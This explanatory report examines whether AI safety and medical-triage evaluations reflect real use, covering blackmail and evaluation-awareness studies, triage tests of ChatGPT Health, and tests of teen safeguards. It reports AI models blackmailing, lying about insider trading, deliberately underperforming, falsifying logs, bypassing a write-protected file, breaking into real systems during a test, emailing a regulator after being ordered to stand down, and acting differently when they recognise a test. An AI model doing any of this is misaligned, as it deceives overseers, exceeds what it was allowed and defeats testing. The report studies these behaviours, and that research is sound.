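Anthropic's researchers had already conceded part of this. They said they had deliberately limited the model's options and knew of no such behaviour in real deployments. They presented the study as a warning about what models could do, not an estimate of how often they would do it. Summerfield and colleagues quote a similar defence from the researchers who ran an earlier experiment, in which a model traded on inside information and then lied about it. Those researchers called the result "an existence proof" and declined to draw conclusions about how likely the behaviour was in practice.

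This defence, which Mook also used for artificial experiments, succeeds for the narrow claim. The 96% is a failure rate for one scenario, and no reweighting could turn it into a rate for companies that use AI agents. But the comparison with an actor is less reassuring when a model controls a real email account, because a threatening email does the same damage whether or not the model was playing a part. Summerfield and colleagues accept that the ability to do harm is itself a risk, though they consider it different in kind from a tendency to do harm unprompted.

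In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's real systems. METR investigated and found in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Behaviour in a test can therefore harm real victims, but the incident is weak evidence of how often agents would do such things in ordinary work, which usually isn't scored.

### Why awareness can push a result either way

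The two main complaints about the blackmail experiment imply opposite errors in the measured rate. One is that the scenario pushed models towards blackmail, which would make the rate too high for ordinary use. The other is that some models held back because they recognised a test, which would make it too low for the same scenario in real life. Both could be true, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

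Li and colleagues note that a model aware of being tested may behave well because it expects someone to judge it, or badly because it concludes that actions in a simulation have no consequences. In tests of ability, it may deliberately underperform or use its knowledge of the test to cheat. A model can also misjudge what the testers want. In a March 2026 post on metagaming, OpenAI describes how a model might correctly identify a test of whether it refuses dangerous instructions, but wrongly conclude that it will be rewarded for obeying them.

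OpenAI found that during training meant to improve its o3 model's abilities, the share of alignment tests in which o3 mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although none of that training involved alignment tests. Metagaming also rose, but in many of the tests the rate of bad behaviour stayed high or increased.

The table shows how two of the tests changed between the end of that training and o3's release.

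| Test | Metagaming | Bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately underperforming | 23.5% to 54.5% | 1.7% to 10.8% |
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% to 2.7% | 95.2% to 0.7% |

OpenAI can't yet tell whether the apparent success in the second row came from o3 learning to behave well for the right reasons or from o3 no longer writing down its reasoning about oversight. If developers train a model not to mention tests, they may lose their main evidence that it recognises when it is being tested.

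*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which Abdelnabi and Salem artificially raised or lowered models' awareness of being tested. Safety-related behaviour changed by different amounts, and in different directions, depending on the model, so testers have no standard correction to apply. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to give any assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

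### Making artificial scenarios more realistic

One response is to make it harder to find clues that a scenario is artificial. People may not be good judges of whether this has worked. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), participants rated a set of test scenarios 4.10 out of 5 for realism on average, but models may notice signs that people overlook.

Researchers therefore often ask a model which of two transcripts, one from a test and one real, is more realistic. If the model couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the test half the time. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked conversations generated by Petri only 10% of the time. For GPT-5.5, the figure was 1%.

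To improve on this, they had Petri's auditor, the model that plays the user and invents the surroundings, draft four versions of each move. A copy of the model under test criticised each draft, and the auditor revised it. After two rounds, the copy chose the version that looked most like real use. This raised the share to 26% for Sonnet 4.6, 23% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6% for GPT-5.5, all still far from half.

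Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini showed more worrying behaviour in more realistic conversations, while GPT-5.5 showed less. In the original tests, the auditor often stated a harmful aim openly, and Sonnet refused. Sonnet was more likely to comply when the auditor hid the same harm in routine work. GPT-5.5's worst behaviour had mostly been drastic action that nobody requested. For example, it emailed a regulator when it had found evidence of wrongdoing, had been bluntly ordered to stand down and had no one else to contact. The more realistic tests never combined those pressures, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through normal channels instead.

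These results support part of the criticism of the blackmail experiment, since removing artificial pressure made one model look safer. But they also show that an unrealistic test can make a model look safer than it is. Evaluation awareness may not be the main reason for either change, because the revised conversations were also longer, subtler and more gradual. Ahlqvist and colleagues also cite Lindner and colleagues, who found that more realistic surroundings and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage by Gemini agents to almost nothing.

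As the conversations became more realistic, the auditor drifted further from the behaviour it was supposed to test, especially with GPT-5.5. The method also lets a copy of the model being tested help design the test. A scheming model could exploit this, though the researchers saw no sign of it.

Another approach is to build tests from real sessions. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took public recordings of people working with coding agents, cut each one partway through and had an auditor continue it. A judge picked these continued sessions over other real ones 42% of the time, compared with 43% for the original recordings and 29% for tests that Petri built from scratch. Part of each continued session was genuine, which probably helped, but the agents also rarely seemed suspicious. In 900 tests, no agent said it was in a test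 and five showed possible signs of suspicion, compared with one possible sign in 100 of the original sessions.

When Williams and colleagues first had a model imitate the tools that coding agents use, a judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. They then gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from the same date, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. This raised the figure to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

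Even a perfectly realistic scenario doesn't show how often the situation arises. Lim and Neo tested three models in three situations where an agent might exceed its instructions. The rate at which the models did so ranged from 1% to 94%, depending mainly on the situation. In one, a write-protected file blocked the task, and the agent could bypass the protection. When the researchers added an explicit rule against bypassing it, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing so entirely, while Kimi K3 sometimes continued.

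## The dispute over ChatGPT Health and medical emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, began testing whether it would send people to hospital when they needed to go. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) published the results in *Nature Medicine* as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care. The paper made headlines for finding that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, meaning it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed.

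OpenAI replied that people don't use the product the way the researchers did. The researchers had released their prompts and the chatbot's answers, so another team could test part of that objection.

### Thirty-three answers to four cases

Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions. One gave only the patient's symptoms and history, while the other added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. The researchers then made 16 variants of each version by changing the patient's race, the patient's sex, whether a friend or relative commented on the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care, such as a lack of insurance. They sent each of the resulting 960 prompts in a new conversation.

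Three doctors on the team assigned each case a level of urgency:

- **A:** stay at home and watch the symptoms
- **B:** make an appointment for some time in the next few weeks
- **C:** get medical attention within 24 to 48 hours
- **D:** go to the emergency department now

For half of the cases, the doctors accepted either of two neighbouring levels. Of the 30 cases with a single right answer, only four were emergencies. These four came from two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, which is a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. Each case was tested in 16 variations, and ChatGPT Health chose C instead of D in 33 of the 64 answers (51.6%).

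| Emergency | Answers that chose C |
|---|---|
| Asthma attack, with test results | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 5 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |

The headline figure would have been 88% if the study had tested only asthma, and 16% if it had tested only ketoacidosis. During peer review, the researchers also tested four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and ChatGPT Health chose the emergency department in all 128 answers. The figure for all six emergencies combined is 17%. None of these figures is the true rate for emergencies in general, because nobody sampled the scenarios from the emergencies people describe to chatbots.

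The 16 variations don't help much with this problem. As one reviewer pointed out, they rarely changed the answer, so the researchers had not really tested the system 960 times.

The asthma failures are still worrying if the researchers' standard is right. The patient had used a rescue inhaler four times and was still wheezing. In the version with test results, the patient's blood carbon dioxide was slightly raised, which the researchers took as a sign of approaching respiratory failure. One ChatGPT Health answer identified this sign but played it down, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

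The study also tested a banner that is supposed to direct people with suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. It appeared in only four of 14 cases. For one patient, a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared every time the prompt gave only symptoms and never when the prompt also included normal test results.

Ramaswamy and colleagues describe the banner as "paradoxically inverted", appearing more reliably for people who had not thought of a method of suicide than for those who had. The evidence for that pattern is weak. According to the study's supplement, the banner appeared in 16 of 96 answers to people with a method in mind and 23 of 96 answers to people with active suicidal thoughts but no method. In each group, every appearance came from a single scenario. The evidence that the banner was unreliable is stronger.

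### OpenAI's objection and the researchers' reply

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold" and misrepresented the product's real-world performance. According to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026), OpenAI said it had built ChatGPT Health for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions and add context, not for giving a verdict on a single message. OpenAI added that only a limited number of people had access and that it was still working on safety before a wider release.

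The prompts were unlike ordinary conversation. In each one, the researchers listed the patient's details under headings and told ChatGPT Health to use only that information. It had to reply with a short explanation, one letter and a percentage for its confidence. In the last line, they told it to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a clarifying question. This ruled out clarifying questions, which OpenAI says the product depends on.

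The journal's *Peer Review File* shows that reviewers had raised the same problem before publication. One wrote that real users' messages are wordy and unstructured, and that people in a true emergency are more likely to call an ambulance than consult a chatbot. Another said the prompts did not represent what a real patient would write, and suggested letting the model answer freely. The editors asked for any available data on actual use. Ramaswamy and colleagues had none, and they had not tried other wordings. They agreed to present the study as a stress test, and listed among its limitations that the model had to answer by choosing a letter.

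They replied that even if emergencies are rare, some people will inevitably describe one to a free service available at any hour, and that a missed emergency can be fatal. This is the usual defence of stress tests, and it is a good one here. OpenAI data cited by Medical Economics suggest that about seven in ten health conversations with ChatGPT take place outside normal clinic hours, when people have fewer alternatives.

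Their reply about wording is less convincing. They argued that real patients leave out details, so if ChatGPT Health misses half of emergencies when it has clean information, its performance with incomplete information is "unlikely to be superior". But in their letter to the reviewers, they conceded that even the direction of the difference needed testing.

Their own results show why. Without test results, ChatGPT Health was less accurate overall (54.6%, versus 77.9% with them), largely because it told too many people with minor problems to see a doctor. But in emergencies it made slightly fewer errors without test results (47%, versus 56% with them), a difference that could easily be due to chance. For ketoacidosis, all five errors occurred in the version with test results, some of which ChatGPT Health treated as reassuring. A patient at home without those results might have received better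 advice.

### Two studies with opposite results

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how much the prompt format had affected the result. ChatGPT Health was not available in their region, so they instead tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through an API. Their work can show whether the format changes the measured failure rate of similar models, but not how ChatGPT Health would have answered a more natural message.

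For their first study, they had AI models write 17 new scenarios under a doctor's direction. Five models received these both in the exam-like format and as ordinary patient messages with no restrictions on the reply. The models chose the right level of urgency 63.6% of the time in the exam format and 70.1% with natural messages, which supported OpenAI's objection.

The largest effect appeared in an asthma case in which the researchers changed only the format of the answer. When the models had to pick a letter, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department, the correct answer, in 4 of 25 attempts, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. When they could answer in their own words, all three recommended emergency care 25 times out of 25. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

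In this first study, the ketoacidosis patient was much more obviously ill than Ramaswamy and colleagues' patient, and the natural messages differed from the exam prompts in several ways at once. To address these weaknesses, the team ran a second study on the original 60 cases, using only the basic version of each. An AI model rewrote the cases as patients might describe them, without adding or removing any facts, and a doctor checked every rewrite and replaced eight. Six models then answered each case in four formats.

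| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with all the original instructions | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's words | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Patient's words | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |

This time, the most natural format did worst. Its accuracy was 3.1 percentage points lower than the original format's, and its under-triage rate for emergencies was three times as high. By coincidence, that rate almost matched the one Ramaswamy and colleagues had reported for ChatGPT Health.

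An earlier version of the paper contained only the first study, and its title attributed triage failures to the format, "not model capability". Fraile Navarro and colleagues now say that their results do not support the general claim that natural conversation fixes triage failures. Anyone who cites the paper as proof that ChatGPT Health would have passed a more realistic test is relying on a conclusion the researchers have withdrawn.

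### When "be seen today" counts as a failure

In the second study, the models' advice in natural conversation seems better than the result suggests. They typically told the ketoacidosis patient with no test results that this looked like ketoacidosis, and that they should check their glucose and ketones immediately and be seen that day. If the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them, the models advised going to the emergency department. They told the asthma patient with no test results to be seen within hours, at an urgent care clinic or an emergency department.

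The four-point scale has no level for "today", which falls between C ("within 24 to 48 hours") and D ("now"). Two AI judges converted each answer to a letter. The researchers had told them to score the main recommendation and ignore advice about what to do if the patient got worse. The judges often chose C, and every emergency answer they counted as under-triage was a C.

The test would record a failure even if the ketoacidosis patient followed the advice, found that their glucose was high and was in the emergency department an hour later. When the same models had to answer the same message by choosing a letter, they chose D for this patient every time.

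Forcing the model to choose had opposite effects in the two studies. In the first, it turned good advice about asthma into a wrong lettered answer, while in the second it turned conditional advice about ketoacidosis into the right one. Across all 60 cases, about 60% of the free-text answers made the need for more urgent care depend on something the model didn't know, and 37% asked the patient at least one question. A test that stops after one message scores these answers as final advice, before the patient can reply.

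The scoring may not explain the whole difference, because the models wrote a new answer for each format and so may have given different advice, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge. Asking a model to choose a letter after it had written its free answer would help separate the effect of the scoring from any change in the advice. The conditional advice could also be worse for some patients than a plain instruction to go to hospital, because it relies on them to check their glucose, understand the reading and act on it.

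The right answers are also in some doubt. A doctor on the replication team reviewed 24 free-text answers, chosen to include many difficult ones, without seeing the judges' scores. The doctor rated 20 of the 23 usable answers as safe. On only six of 15 disputed answers, the doctor chose a level of urgency that Ramaswamy and colleagues would have accepted. The doctor also disagreed that the asthma attack required the emergency department, and asthma accounts for 28 of the original 33 failures. This was one doctor's opinion of a small sample, but the original standard came from only three doctors, who had worked from the same set of guidelines.

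### Psychiatric emergencies and 15 other models

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, spring 2026) used more emergencies and a similar four-level scale. It tested 15 models on 112 cases, including 28 emergencies. The models under-triaged the emergency in 23 of 415 answers, or 5.5%. The plausible range for the true rate is wide, from about 2% to 16%, because answers to the same case or from the same model tend to fail together.

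Of the models' 786 errors, 763 were the opposite mistake, recommending care that was too urgent. Models that missed fewer emergencies also tended to raise more false alarms. An under-triage rate is therefore hard to interpret on its own, since a chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would never miss an emergency. ChatGPT Health, by contrast, sent none of the patients with minor problems to the emergency department.

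Weilnhammer and colleagues also tested the models without the four-level scale, asking them to write one sentence about what to do and how soon. The models recommended immediate care in 96.2% of emergencies, compared with 94.4% when they had to choose a level, so free text doesn't always make triage look worse. Asking for a single sentence that included a time probably left less room for the conditional plans that had caused problems in the replication.

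This study doesn't show that ChatGPT Health's failures were caused by the test, because it covered different illnesses and tested models through an API, without the rest of the consumer product. It also shares the limitation OpenAI complained about, since each model received one long message, typically more than 500 words, containing every fact it needed. Two of the researchers work for Microsoft, which makes a competing health chatbot.

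The study does add evidence that urgency is partly a matter of opinion. Fifty clinicians rated the cases, and two clinicians rating the same case chose the same level only 63% of the time. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.50 out of 1, compared with 0.90 for the three doctors in the ChatGPT Health study.

### When members of the public do the asking

None of these tests involved a patient. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what care was needed and which conditions might be responsible. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ for as long as they liked. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which was usually a search engine or a trusted website.

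When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. These users were no better than the control group at choosing care, and worse at identifying conditions.

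The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of their conversations with people, partly because people had left out important symptoms. When they did mention one, many people left it out of their final answer. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with incomplete information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model had asked.

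Small differences in wording could also matter a great deal. Two people described symptoms of the same condition, bleeding around the brain, in similar terms. Bean explained to Riddle (2026), in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, that the one who reported "the worst headache I've ever had" was told to go to the emergency room, while the other was told to stay at home.

These results support Ramaswamy and colleagues' prediction that real users would not do better, and weaken OpenAI's suggestion that conversation solves the problem. Participants could have as many exchanges as they wanted, and still did worse than the models alone. However, the study measured what people decided, while the ChatGPT Health study measured what the chatbot advised, and people can ignore good advice.

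The participants were also imagining an illness, and the models date from 2024. OpenAI told Riddle that it had since corrected some of the problems the study found. Newer models may ask better questions, but that needs testing with people. When Bean and colleagues had a model play the patient, it identified a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. The simulated patients' scores also did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult.

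A smaller randomised trial, *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, found a similar lack of overall benefit. People chose the right level of care 54.8% of the time before consulting ChatGPT and 54.2% afterwards. They recognised 68.2% of emergencies before and 90.9% afterwards, but the trial included too few emergencies to rule out chance. If that improvement is real, an average over all cases would hide the benefit most relevant to this dispute.

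### How much of OpenAI's objection holds up

OpenAI is right that the 51.6% figure does not show how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in ordinary use. The figure is based on two illnesses, and the replication shows that changing the answer format can triple the measured rate for the same cases. In Kane's argument from score to conclusion, the figure fails at generalisation, a step that comes before the question of whether the prompts resemble real messages.

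OpenAI is also right that follow-up questions matter, since models left to answer freely often ask them. But a question helps only if the patient answers it and the model uses the answer well. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) reports that models given a case in stages tend to stick to the patient's first complaint instead of accounting for later evidence.

The evidence does not support OpenAI's suggestion that ChatGPT Health performs better in the real world. The company's published replies to the study included no failure rate from real conversations. The study with members of the public suggests that it could perform worse in ordinary use.

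The format also can't explain why ChatGPT Health did worse than other systems on identical prompts. The six models in the replication chose the emergency department in all 12 answers to the original prompt for the asthma patient with test results. ChatGPT Health chose C for that prompt and for 12 of its 15 variations. Weilnhammer and colleagues report that OpenEvidence, another medical AI system, under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies on the same benchmark. Ramaswamy and colleagues' records list a version of GPT-5 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, as the model behind ChatGPT Health at the time, which may account for some of the gap.

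For the asthma patient without test results, however, the six models also chose C in 8 of 12 answers to the original prompt, so this failure was not unique to ChatGPT Health. The doctor who reviewed the replication's answers would not have called it a failure.

The objection also does little to weaken the finding about the crisis banner. A person who mentions thoughts of an overdose should see the banner whether or not they also paste in normal blood results. Even an unusual prompt shows that the safeguard can fail, though not how often it does.

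OpenAI told Pulse Today that it continuously updates the model, so results from January may no longer apply. Tests of newer models still find missed emergencies, but at lower rates. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* used patients' questions about breathing problems. In high-risk cases, 4 of ChatGPT-5.5's 50 answers recommended less urgent care than the patient needed, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. The cases differ from those Ramaswamy and colleagues used, so these results don't show how much ChatGPT Health has improved.

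Fraile Navarro and colleagues think the most important missing experiment is a conversation in which the model can ask questions before it decides, and every model gets the same scripted answers. Running it on ChatGPT Health would directly test OpenAI's main claim. It would show whether the chatbot asks the right questions, but only a study with real users could show whether people know how to answer them.

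## The dispute over ChatGPT's safeguards for teenagers

Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested models through an API because ChatGPT Health was not available in their region. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online harm, had earlier used the API to test how ChatGPT treats teenagers because they wanted a large number of replies. The Center published that study in August 2025 as *Fake Friend* and summarised it in *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025).

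The researchers opened ChatGPT accounts for three invented 13-year-olds. Bridget was depressed and had suicidal thoughts, Sophie was fixated on losing weight, and Brad wanted to impress his friends with alcohol and drugs. The researchers held conversations of up to two hours on each account, using 20 prepared prompts per character. ChatGPT wrote a suicide plan within 65 minutes.

They then sent all 60 prompts through the API 20 times each and judged 53% of the 1,200 replies harmful (638 replies, according to Education Week, 2025). According to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, ChatGPT typically warned against the risky activity before giving detailed plans for it. OpenAI said it was still improving how ChatGPT handles sensitive situations. Newser's *Watchdog Slams 'Ineffective' ChatGPT Guardrails for Teens* notes that the company did not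 directly address the findings.

The 1,200 replies came from only 60 prompts, each sent 20 times, and repeating a prompt gives no information about other prompts. If the model always gave the same kind of answer to the same prompt, the sample would amount to 60 replies, and the plausible range for similar prompts would be about 41% to 65% instead of 50% to 56%.

The conversations in the app show that ChatGPT could give dangerous advice to someone registered as 13. But the 53% failure rate comes from API replies, so it measures the model without the rest of the product, including protections that depend on the age on a ChatGPT account.

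### The same questions in the app and through the API

Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, measured how much a model's test results can differ between the API and the app. They used 401 multiple-choice questions from the benchmarks BBQ, which tests for social bias, and SafetyBench, which covers seven areas of safety. They put each question to GPT-5.3 Instant three times through the API and three times in the ChatGPT app, then did the same with web search turned on. The table shows how often the model answered correctly.

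| Benchmark | Web search | API | App |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Off | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| BBQ | On | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench | Off | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| SafetyBench | On | 80.6% | 84.4% |

On SafetyBench, the app did worse than the API without search and better than the API with search, and both differences were statistically significant. Testers therefore can't assume that using the API will consistently make a model look safer or less safe.

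Some of the variation was chance, since the model sometimes changed its answer when asked again in the same way. On SafetyBench without search, two API replies to the same question disagreed 4.3% of the time, and two app replies disagreed 8.2% of the time. An API reply and an app reply disagreed 10.3% of the time, so the choice between API and app had a modest effect beyond chance.

This doesn't tell us what the Center would have found if it had sent all 1,200 prompts in the app, because answering a quiz about safety is very different from talking to a suicidal teenager. Encarnación and colleagues also used ChatGPT without logging in, so they did not test any protections for teenagers. They recorded only six refusals in the whole study, far too few to show whether the app refuses dangerous requests more often than the API.

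The distinction has probably become more important since *Fake Friend* came out. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month later, in September 2025, and has since added a set of features for teenagers, none of which an API test would cover.

### The Center's second test

In November 2026, the Center published a follow-up, *Safety Not Found*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), which is based on the group's press release, reports that 41% of ChatGPT's replies to simulated children were harmful. The figure rose to 82% when the testers used simple techniques to get round its refusals. ChatGPT also failed to notify parents almost every time a simulated child seemed to be in crisis.

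The article includes no response from OpenAI and does not say how many prompts the testers sent. The parental alerts must have involved ChatGPT accounts, because the API does not send such alerts, but the other replies could have come from either ChatGPT or the API. Without those details, the fall from 53% to 41% is weak evidence that ChatGPT improved. Different prompts could easily have caused the fall, especially since a change of tactics doubled the failure rate within the second test.

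The group says its research is helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI, and it argues that "the stakes are too high for safeguards to fail even once." By that standard, one confirmed failure is enough to show that the safeguards are inadequate, however often teenagers send such messages. But a chatbot that talks to millions of teenagers will almost certainly fail at least once, so a parent can't use this standard to choose between two products.

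### What Common Sense Media found

OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. It is a collection of settings, filters and other features, not a separate model. OpenAI turns it on for users it knows or suspects are between 13 and 17.

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts in July and early August, then repeated the tests after the launch. It used more than 4,000 prompts, about half in each round. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18.

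Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media says in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) that parents would take three promises from OpenAI's announcements: the chatbot would tell them if their child was in trouble, would not act like a friend, and would help with learning instead of just doing the homework. It makes sense to test the first promise with conversations in which a child is in trouble, however rare they are.

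However, Torney's version of the promise is stronger than OpenAI's. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) offers parents notifications "in limited high-risk situations". It also says that the company's own tests for under-18s use challenging cases, so OpenAI evidently agrees that a useful test of these safeguards doesn't have to resemble average use.

Before the mental-health tests, three child and adolescent psychiatrists judged that 201 of the 390 prompts warranted a crisis resource, so the testers could not change their standard after seeing the replies. The testers counted a referral as missed if ChatGPT did not mention a crisis hotline, a specific kind of professional, or a general medical resource. The table shows the results for the 201 prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

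| What the reply included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| General medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

ChatGPT therefore missed 26% of the warranted referrals after the launch, which headlines reported as "more than one in four." But it had missed 23% before the launch, and the difference of about six prompts could be due to chance. It also gave hotline referrals for about 20 fewer prompts after the launch, which is better evidence of a change.

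Some of the 26% would also look less serious if a miss were defined differently. A reply counted as a miss if it told a teenager to speak to a parent but mentioned no hotline or medical help. That advice may be enough for some problems, but not when the parent is the danger.

The results varied by subject. Hotline referrals fell from 63% to 3% for depression but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. For suicide and self-harm, ChatGPT offered at least one of the three resources 88% of the time in both periods, below the 95% the Institute required. As with the triage tests, the miss rate means little without the false-alarm rate, and ChatGPT also offered crisis resources for 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which warranted them.

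The Institute acknowledges several limitations. It ran its two rounds of testing one after the other, so OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between them. Testing adult accounts with the same prompts in both rounds would have helped separate the effects of such a change from those of the teen features. The Institute also did not calculate how often its raters agreed, ran all its tests from the San Francisco Bay Area, and did not test voice conversations or image generation.

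ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other technology companies, including ones whose products it evaluates. The Institute says it keeps complete editorial independence. A tester funded by OpenAI might be tempted to be lenient, but leniency would hardly explain the worst rating on the Institute's scale.

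The testers found that ChatGPT generally did not provide methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food, and that it consistently refused explicit sexual role-play. The following month, the Center reported that ChatGPT had recommended ways to self-harm, which is hard to reconcile with the testers' findings. The two groups may have used different prompts, definitions of harm or versions of the product.

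### Three objections about different things

OpenAI complained that the tests did not reflect how its safeguards work in practice. Its more specific objections, reported by Fried, rely on different meanings of "unrepresentative".

| OpenAI's objection | What it implies was unlike real use | Finding it challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Many parent and teen accounts had not finished linking | The product's settings | New accounts produced no parental alerts |
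| Age prediction can take up to two weeks | The user and the account's history | Adult accounts never switched to teen mode |
| Its own data show more hotlines displayed to under-18s | The mix of conversations | Hotline referrals fell after the launch |

None of these objections concerns how the testers worded their prompts. The Youth AI Safety Institute says in *How we conduct AI risk assessments* that it draws partly on real conversations between children. But those conversations may differ from what children type to a chatbot, and neither side has presented a comparison with real messages from teenagers.

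The Institute and OpenAI also disagree about Study Hours, which parents can schedule so that new chats start in a tutoring mode. The Institute found that teenagers could easily leave that mode and get finished homework. OpenAI told Fried that this flexibility was intentional. Both sides agree that teenagers can do this, so testing with more realistic prompts would not resolve the dispute.

### Parental alerts that never arrived

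For one test of the alerts, the Institute created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each to a parent account. Testers played four teenagers dealing with suicidal thoughts, self-harm or eating disorders, and made the danger explicit from the first few messages. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and none produced an alert.

OpenAI then told the Institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. The company updated a help page to mention the delay, and *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* now warns that the delay may last "up to a few hours". The testers checked their records and found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. They stood by their conclusion but did not say how many accounts were in each group.

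With 12 valid tests, a lack of alerts would imply with 95% confidence that the chance of an alert in such a conversation is below about 22%, which would be damning for a safeguard against suicide. With only four valid tests, the chance could be as high as 53%. That would still be a poor result, but it would be compatible with a system that catches half of such conversations.

Two of the four characters had eating disorders, and OpenAI did not start sending alerts about eating disorders until 10 September. Any conversations these characters had before then could not have triggered an eating-disorder alert, even on a fully linked account.

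The Institute received four alerts elsewhere in its testing. Before the launch, an account that sent 990 prompts over several weeks triggered two alerts, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it. An account that sent 450 prompts after the launch triggered the other two, both within an hour of the relevant tests. The faster alerts suggest an improvement, since Common Sense Media had found in October 2025 that alerts often took more than 24 hours to arrive.

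The Institute concludes from this pattern that alerts depend more on an account's history of sensitive conversations than on the severity of any one message. That is possible, but the accounts that produced alerts were also paid and had been in use for weeks, while those that produced none were free and new. To separate these explanations, testers could link an account, use it only for homework for a month, and then disclose a crisis. The Institute suspects that a teenager in that position would be no better protected, but it did not run the test.

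According to ABC News, OpenAI said that "the bulk of their testing" may have ended before parental controls were fully active. This is a strong objection to the results from accounts that had not finished linking, but a much weaker one to the assessment as a whole. The mental-health tests ran for weeks, and at least two of the accounts used in them produced alerts. A delay in activating alerts also wouldn't explain why ChatGPT left a hotline out of its reply.

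A new account is also a realistic case. Some teenagers will describe a crisis on the day a worried parent links their account, and before the help page changed, parents had no obvious way to know about the delay.

### Seven days to recognise a 13-year-old

The Institute also tested what happens when a teenager registers as an adult. Testers created accounts with a registered age of 19, then sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days on subjects such as puberty, school clubs and middle-school homework. They also said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the stated age of 13 in its replies but never moved the accounts into the teen experience.

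OpenAI says it deliberately does not rely on a stated age alone. Its system for estimating age can take up to two weeks, so the test ended too soon to show that the system had failed. The system also considers when and how people use their accounts, and the testers may not have used theirs as real teenagers do. Few 13-year-olds send 1,000 prompts in a week about a carefully chosen range of childhood topics.

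But the test shows that someone can tell ChatGPT they are 13 and go at least a week without the full teen protections. OpenAI says such users get some extra protection in the meantime, though less than ChatGPT for Teens provides. It announced in August that it automatically places people who "state their age is between 13 and 17" in the teen experience. OpenAI may have meant the age given at registration, but parents could reasonably have expected the rule to apply to what a child says in a conversation.

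### More hotlines displayed, more referrals missed

The Institute found that hotline referrals fell after the launch. OpenAI's third objection is that its larger-scale data show an increase in hotlines displayed to under-18s during the period studied. Both findings can be correct, although they seem to contradict each other.

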